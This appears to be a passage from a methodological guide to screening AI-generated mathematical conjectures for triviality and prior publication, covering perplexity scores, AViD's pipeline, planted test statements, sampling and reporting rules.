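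1. **Recovery by search.** Divide the length of a new proof of the step by the size of the original proof, and subtract the result from 1. The new proof may use at most 50 tactic applications.
2. **Resemblance.** Group Mathlib's theorems by topic and use Mahalanobis distance to estimate how typical the step would be in each group. Keep the highest probability.
3. **Surprise.** Take the smaller of these two numbers, but no less than 1/501, and compute its negative natural logarithm. The 501 comes from a shortlist of 500 library facts, plus one.
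4. **Perplexity.** Average the surprise over all steps, weighted by the size of their original proofs, and take the exponential. The result lies between 1 and 501.

The test case was Claude's proof that at least two thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are simple (not repeated) and lie on a certain line. The previous record was 5/12. The Riemann Hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros lie on this line. Alpöge and Furman (2026) present the proof in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

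The proof's perplexity was 388.23, and 1,992 of its 2,399 steps had the highest possible surprise. Das and Banerjee conclude that the proof is non-trivial. That is very likely true, but the perplexity adds little evidence for it because they scored no routine proof for comparison. They point to 367 steps that were scored as recoverable, which shows that the method doesn't rate every step as surprising but not what an ordinary textbook proof would score.

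They also worked out the recovered lengths by reading the formal proof rather than by running a prover on the steps, and they say that a real prover might have given different values. One of these lengths is the 13 given earlier for the proof's eigenvalue inequality, known as the rank–trace inequality. For that step, the search part is 1 − 13/150 = 0.913. The resemblance part is only 0.048, so the step's surprise is −log 0.048, or about 3.04.

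The inequality is easier than this suggests. In the simplest case, a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues p that are all at least 0, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at least 2∑p − ∑p², because 2p − p² is never more than 1. Alpöge and Furman prove the full version in about half a page from von Neumann's 1937 inequality. The perplexity method flagged this step as highly surprising, but it also flagged 2,031 others, so 85% of the steps had that label.

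The search part also mis-scores very short proofs. If a step has size 2 and a prover recovers it with two tactics, the formula gives 1 − 2/2 = 0, so the step gets the highest possible surprise, just as if the prover had failed. Conversely, a long-winded original proof makes a step look easier to recover.

Weighting by size adds another distortion. One step in the zeta proof has size 3,077,374,112, about 20 million times that of the rank–trace inequality. This step has the highest surprise even though it closely resembles existing library material. Das and Banerjee acknowledge that large but ordinary steps like this inflate the result.

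A new conjecture has no perplexity until someone proves it and formalises the proof in Lean. Even then, the score applies to that proof and not to the theorem. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) gives another argument for the zeta result, and that argument could score quite differently. A textbook theorem can also have a surprising new proof, so perplexity can't show that a statement is new, though it might help someone decide whether a method deserves attention.

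### A test for any score

A score is useful for screening only if known trivial statements score low when they are written in technical vocabulary. New definitions can make such statements hard to recognise, so the test should include some. With B_Q already defined, it is easy to write several:

- B_Q(x) is at most the number of primes up to x. Each smaller count is at most the number of primes with remainder r, and no prime has two remainders.
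- B_Q(x) never decreases as x grows, because none of the counts does.
- The repaired bound on twin primes holds for every Q and x.

Each trivial statement needs a written derivation and a second version in plain words, which should score about the same as the original. The test also needs difficult theorems that use the same vocabulary, such as Brun's theorem that the sum of 1/p + 1/(p + 2) over all twin primes is finite. The developer can then count how often a difficult theorem scores above a trivial one. Guessing would give 50%, and if the formula doesn't do much better than that, it is mostly measuring vocabulary.

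Das's score, as currently defined, can't pass this test because Chowla's conjecture has the lowest possible score, so no trivial statement can score below it.

For a score based on proofs, the trivial cases should include routine textbook arguments that are missing from Mathlib, and the same proof with and without padding. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) ran a similar test on a score that measures how unexpected a proof's library facts are, compared with the proofs of similar theorems. Somani built artificial proofs that reach an existing theorem by an unnecessary detour, and the program detected them. However, half of this check was inactive on the real data, because the program had not extracted the smaller proofs inside each proof.

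Somani also compared the score with human judgement, which neither of the other two papers did. Three topology specialists read pairs of proofs and chose the one with the less standard route. The score matched the majority's choice on 53 of 76 pairs (70%) and the best of four language-model set-ups matched it on 60 (79%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Somani says that the score doesn't measure difficulty or importance, and that it can't detect novelty that lies mainly in a definition.

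## Putting the checks in order and measuring what they miss

A screener who has tactics, a formal library, a literature index and a model judge has to decide what order to run them in, and then find out how many known statements none of them catches. AViD provides a worked-out order to start from.

### AViD's order and its eight verdicts

AViD takes a formalised statement through up to five steps:

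1. It runs the six triviality tactics. If one proves the statement, AViD stops.
2. It searches Mathlib with Leandex.
3. If Leandex returns nothing usable, it tries `exact?`.
4. If Mathlib seems to have no match, it queries TheoremSearch and Matlas. It discards weak text matches, later papers and the paper under review.
5. A language model compares each remaining candidate with the statement.

Porto defines eight verdicts:

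| Verdict | When AViD issues it |
|---|---|
| Trivial | A tactic proves the statement. |
| Match pending | Mathlib has a match, but there is no proof to compare. |
| New proof | Mathlib has a match, and the two proofs use mostly different facts. |
| Redundant | Mathlib has a match, and the two proofs use much the same facts. |
| Inconclusive | Mathlib has a match, but filtering leaves no facts to compare. |
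| Known in the literature | The judge calls a published statement equivalent. |
| Grey zone | The judge calls a published statement a generalisation or a special case. |
| New statement | No search finds a match. |

The verdicts "new proof", "redundant" and "inconclusive" require a proof of the statement, so they don't apply to an unproved conjecture. They also depend heavily on how the proof is translated into Lean. AViD treats two proofs as different if their distance is above 0.5. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 facts, which gives a distance of 13/18, or 0.72. But when Porto formalised Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, both became a call to the same Mathlib theorem, and their distance was exactly 0.5, too low to count as different.

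A person reviews the statements in the grey zone, which covers two very different cases. If the published theorem is more general, it may imply the conjecture, as δα ≤ Δμ implies α ≤ μ for regular graphs. If the theorem is only a special case, the conjecture may still be new. A screener should therefore record which statement implies the other and send the likely known conjectures to the reviewer first.

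The verdict "new statement" is too strong. AViD gave it to the 2012 paper after the date check removed the 2018 match, but the author had withdrawn that paper because its result was already known. "No match found" would have been accurate.

### Why cheap tests go first

Each test reduces the work for the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tactics take 80 seconds per statement and remove 20% of 1,000 statements. A literature search takes ten minutes per statement, including a person's time, and would remove 12% of the same list. Running the tactics first takes

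1,000 × 80 + 800 × 600 = 560,000 seconds, or about 156 hours.

Running the search first takes

1,000 × 600 + 880 × 80 = 670,400 seconds, or about 186 hours.

The figure to compare is the cost per statement removed, which is 400 seconds for the tactics and 5,000 for the search.

An early test must also have few false alarms, because a new statement that it wrongly removes never reaches the later tests. Later tests may still catch a known statement that it misses. Three tests in a row that each lose 5% of the new statements would reduce 700 new statements to about 600.

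The tactics are safe in this respect because a success is a proof, which can mislead only if the Lean translation is wrong. Leandex is much riskier without a similarity threshold. In Porto's test on 24 theorems, Leandex matched every theorem it received, so the literature search never ran. It would be safer to run `exact?` first, since its matches come with a proof, and to treat Leandex's results as leads that someone has to check.

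Once a check flags a statement, a screener who only wants to delete such statements can skip the remaining checks. Someone who wants complete labels has to run them all, because a statement that `simp` can prove may also have a published source.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 statements remain after the proof assistant's checks, and 300 of them are already known. The index covers 150 of the known statements, and the search returns all of them. The judge correctly labels 80% of these as known, so the screen catches 120 known statements and misses 180. The judge also wrongly labels 5% of the 700 new statements as known, so the screen removes 35 new statements as well.

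That leaves 845 statements, of which 180 (about 21%) are known. Without the literature search and the judge, the share would have been 30%.

| Version of the screen | Known caught | Known missed | New lost | Left | Known share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 120 | 180 | 35 | 845 | 21.3% |
| Perfect judge | 150 | 150 | 0 | 850 | 17.6% |
| Index covers 90% | 216 | 84 | 35 | 749 | 11.2% |
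| Both improvements | 270 | 30 | 0 | 730 | 4.1% |

Better coverage can help much more than a better judge here. The judge already recognises 80% of the known statements that are covered, so a perfect judge would multiply recall by only 1.25, while full coverage would double it. A perfect judge would catch 150 known statements, but the original judge would catch as many if coverage rose from 50% to 62.5%.

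A larger index might also cause more false alarms. If false alarms doubled to 70, the known share at 90% coverage would rise only from 11.2% to 11.8%, but the screen would wrongly remove 35 more new statements. A person who checks the evidence for every removal, as the judging protocol requires, should recover most of them.

The example assumes an optimistic retrieval rate. If the search engine returned only 45% of the indexed results, the share TheoremSearch found in its test, the original screen would catch 54 known statements and miss 246. About 27% of the remaining 911 statements would then be known, only slightly below the original 30%. In that case, retrieval would have the most room for improvement, and trying more wordings and a second search tool would be a sensible first step.

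### Planting statements with known answers

A screener cannot know a real screen's coverage or its judge's accuracy in advance, but can estimate both by mixing test statements into the generator's output, in the same style and notation, without telling the judge or the reviewers which ones they are. Three groups of test statements are useful.

To test the screen with known theorems in altered wording, the screener should choose the theorems without looking at the index, for instance by picking random entries from a review database such as zbMATH. Choosing them from the index would hide every gap in its coverage. For each missed theorem, the screener records whether the source was missing from the index, the search failed to return it, or the judge failed to recognise it. If the screen catches 40 of 100 planted theorems, and 50 of the 60 misses were not in the index, expanding the index should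 come before replacing the judge.

Some trivial statements are written in technical vocabulary, such as "the independence number of a graph is at most the chromatic number of its complement". The complement joins exactly the pairs of vertices that the graph doesn't, and the chromatic number is the fewest colours that give joined vertices different colours. Every pair of vertices in an independent set is joined in the complement, so each of them needs its own colour. These statements have to be added before the tactics run. When the tactics fail on one, someone should check the Lean translation before concluding that the tactics are at fault.

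**Unpublished theorems** can be used to measure false alarms, because the screen should find no source for them. A screener could ask colleagues for a few, much as Abouzaid et al. did for First Proof. A reported match still needs checking, because someone else may have already published the theorem.

The judge may recognise a planted theorem from its training data, which would make the screen look better at catching obscure results than it is. The screener can avoid this by planting theorems published after the judge's training cutoff, so that the judge has to search to find the correct source. These theorems test only recent literature, so older ones should form a separate group with its own score. The screener can also ask the judge to source each older theorem with search turned off, and score separately the ones it can source.

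Web access creates another leak, because the answers may be online. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested proof checkers on solutions whose referee reports were public. Its agents could search the web but were banned from GitHub and the First Proof website, and the paper describes an audit of the sites they visited. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that published solutions may also end up in the training data of later models, so a screener should keep the answer key offline and replace the planted statements when the judge changes.

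If the screener uses some planted theorems to set a similarity threshold, it must use different ones to test that threshold. Jiang and colleagues recommend splitting mathematical data by problem family instead of by individual theorem, so all rewordings of one theorem should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the screener could tune the threshold on one wording of a theorem and test it on another, which would inflate the score.

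### Labelling a random sample

Planted statements show how well the screen catches trivial or known results disguised in ways that a person thought of. Specialists have to label a random sample of the conjectures that pass the screen to find out what it missed in the generator's output.

For a large list, the sample size n for a margin of error e at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected share of known statements. Using p = 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest n. For a list of N statements, the screener can reduce this to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), which gives these sizes, rounded up:

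| Margin of error | Very long list | List of 845 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 | 87 |
| ±5 percentage points | 385 | 265 |
| ±3 percentage points | 1,068 | 472 |

If two specialists each spend half an hour on every statement, a sample of 265 takes 265 hours of their combined time and a sample of 87 takes 87 hours. Many projects will have to accept a margin of error of ±10 points.

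The formula works poorly if the specialists find no known statements. In a sample of 60 without any, the true share could still be about 5%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

The sample must come from the whole list. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) had a language model read 32,944 mathematics papers for disclosures of AI use. For the manual check, they first selected about 5,000 papers that mentioned names of AI models, then sampled from those, so the check could miss disclosures that named no model. Similarly, if specialists labelled only survivors with a close match in the index, they would miss errors among the other survivors.

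Specialists also miss sources, so their count of known statements is usually too low. Suppose they identify 40 of the 265 sampled statements as known, or 15.1%. If they recognise only 70% of known statements, the true share is about 15.1/0.7, or 21.6%. Adding some known theorems to the sample and counting how many the specialists recognise gives an estimate of that 70%.

Comparing two specialists' lists gives another estimate of how many known statements were missed. If one specialist finds 30, the other finds 28, and 21 are on both lists, they have found 37 between them. The estimated total is 30 × 28/21 = 40, so about three are missing. This assumes that the two make independent errors. Specialists from the same field may well miss the same forgotten paper, in which case the true total is higher.

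The statements that the screen removed need checking too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked all 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in a set of machine-written proofs, and overturned three. In all three cases, the proposition was only about square numbers, but the human reference proof also covered cubes, so the judge had wrongly marked the machine's proof as incomplete. A screen could make a similar mistake if its judge compares a conjecture with everything a paper proves instead of only the relevant theorem.

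### When to call a specialist

A screener can decide when to stop searching by adding search tools one at a time and counting the planted theorems caught so far. If the total rises from 40 to 52 with a second tool and to 53 with a third, a fourth is unlikely to add much. The statements that remain may still be known, since all the tools may lack the same books.

Some statements should go to a specialist before that point, including grey-zone matches that nobody can settle in ten lines, statements that use another field's definitions, and anything someone plans to announce as a discovery. The people who wrote the papers with the closest matches are good to ask, because they know which papers they built on and which results they stated only as remarks.

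They may also recognise a borrowed proof. OpenAI released a proof that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument presented as original, which first appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator. Miller called this effectively plagiarism. The estimate can still be new even if the argument is not.

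### What to write at the end

A result should name the search and leave out the word "new", as the contributors did when they described problem 728. An invented example for one conjecture might read:

> As of 5 November 2026, we have found no earlier source for Conjecture 17. We tested it against Mathlib with `exact?`, searched TheoremSearch and Matlas with six queries each, and read the first 20 results for every query. The closest match covers only bipartite graphs. One specialist in graph theory did not recognise the result. The same screen caught 40 of 100 planted theorems.

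Most reports leave out the last sentence, which affects how far readers can rely on "no earlier source found". A full record would also include the exact queries and the software versions. For a whole list, the report should also give the number of statements at each stage and the specialists' count in the random sample, with its margin of error.

The date matters because the literature grows quickly. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, gives 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, up from 26,646 a year earlier. Results also change after release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026 with protocols for revisions and citations. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a shared sign error. A comparison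 with one of these papers should therefore name the version.

### Reporting rules from 2026

Several groups have published rules that bear on such reports, mostly about disclosure and responsibility. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Alper, Barany and colleagues recommend that each paper include a separate section disclosing the tools used. They hold the human authors solely responsible for citing earlier work completely and accurately, and expect them to look actively for the sources behind a result. Authors who can't attribute a result satisfactorily should say so in the paper. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

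The declaration does not require a log of failed searches. Jiang and colleagues' reporting checklist for AI-assisted mathematics comes closer, since it covers the procedure for finding earlier work, any priority claims and unresolved objections, and the number of attempted targets, including failures. A screener who follows it would have to disclose that the 845 remaining statements came from an original 1,000, but would not have to estimate how many known results the search missed.

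CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence of unchecked model output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This gives authors a strong reason to open every source a model cites, but the reported examples don't include failing to cite a real paper.

A result can pass a formal proof repository's checks and still be already known. According to the submission template on Reservoir, Lean's package index, for Palomar, a registry of formalised results, a passing check shows only that Lean accepts the project and that the recorded solution proves the recorded statement with the permitted axioms. The template explicitly excludes novelty from what the check establishes. LeanFrontier, a library of machine-generated mathematics that also accepts conjectures, rejects duplicates mechanically, but a contribution that passes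 its duplicate check may already have been published in a journal.

The *Aims and scope* of *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* encourages reviewers to consider whether someone has formalised the topic before, and in which proof assistant. This question is narrower than whether the theorem is new, and the journal does not make it a requirement. It is still useful to a screener, because a result may be in Isabelle's libraries or in a Lean project outside Mathlib. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that model-written formalisations often take a form that is hard to incorporate into Mathlib, so `exact?` may miss a theorem that someone has already checked in Lean.
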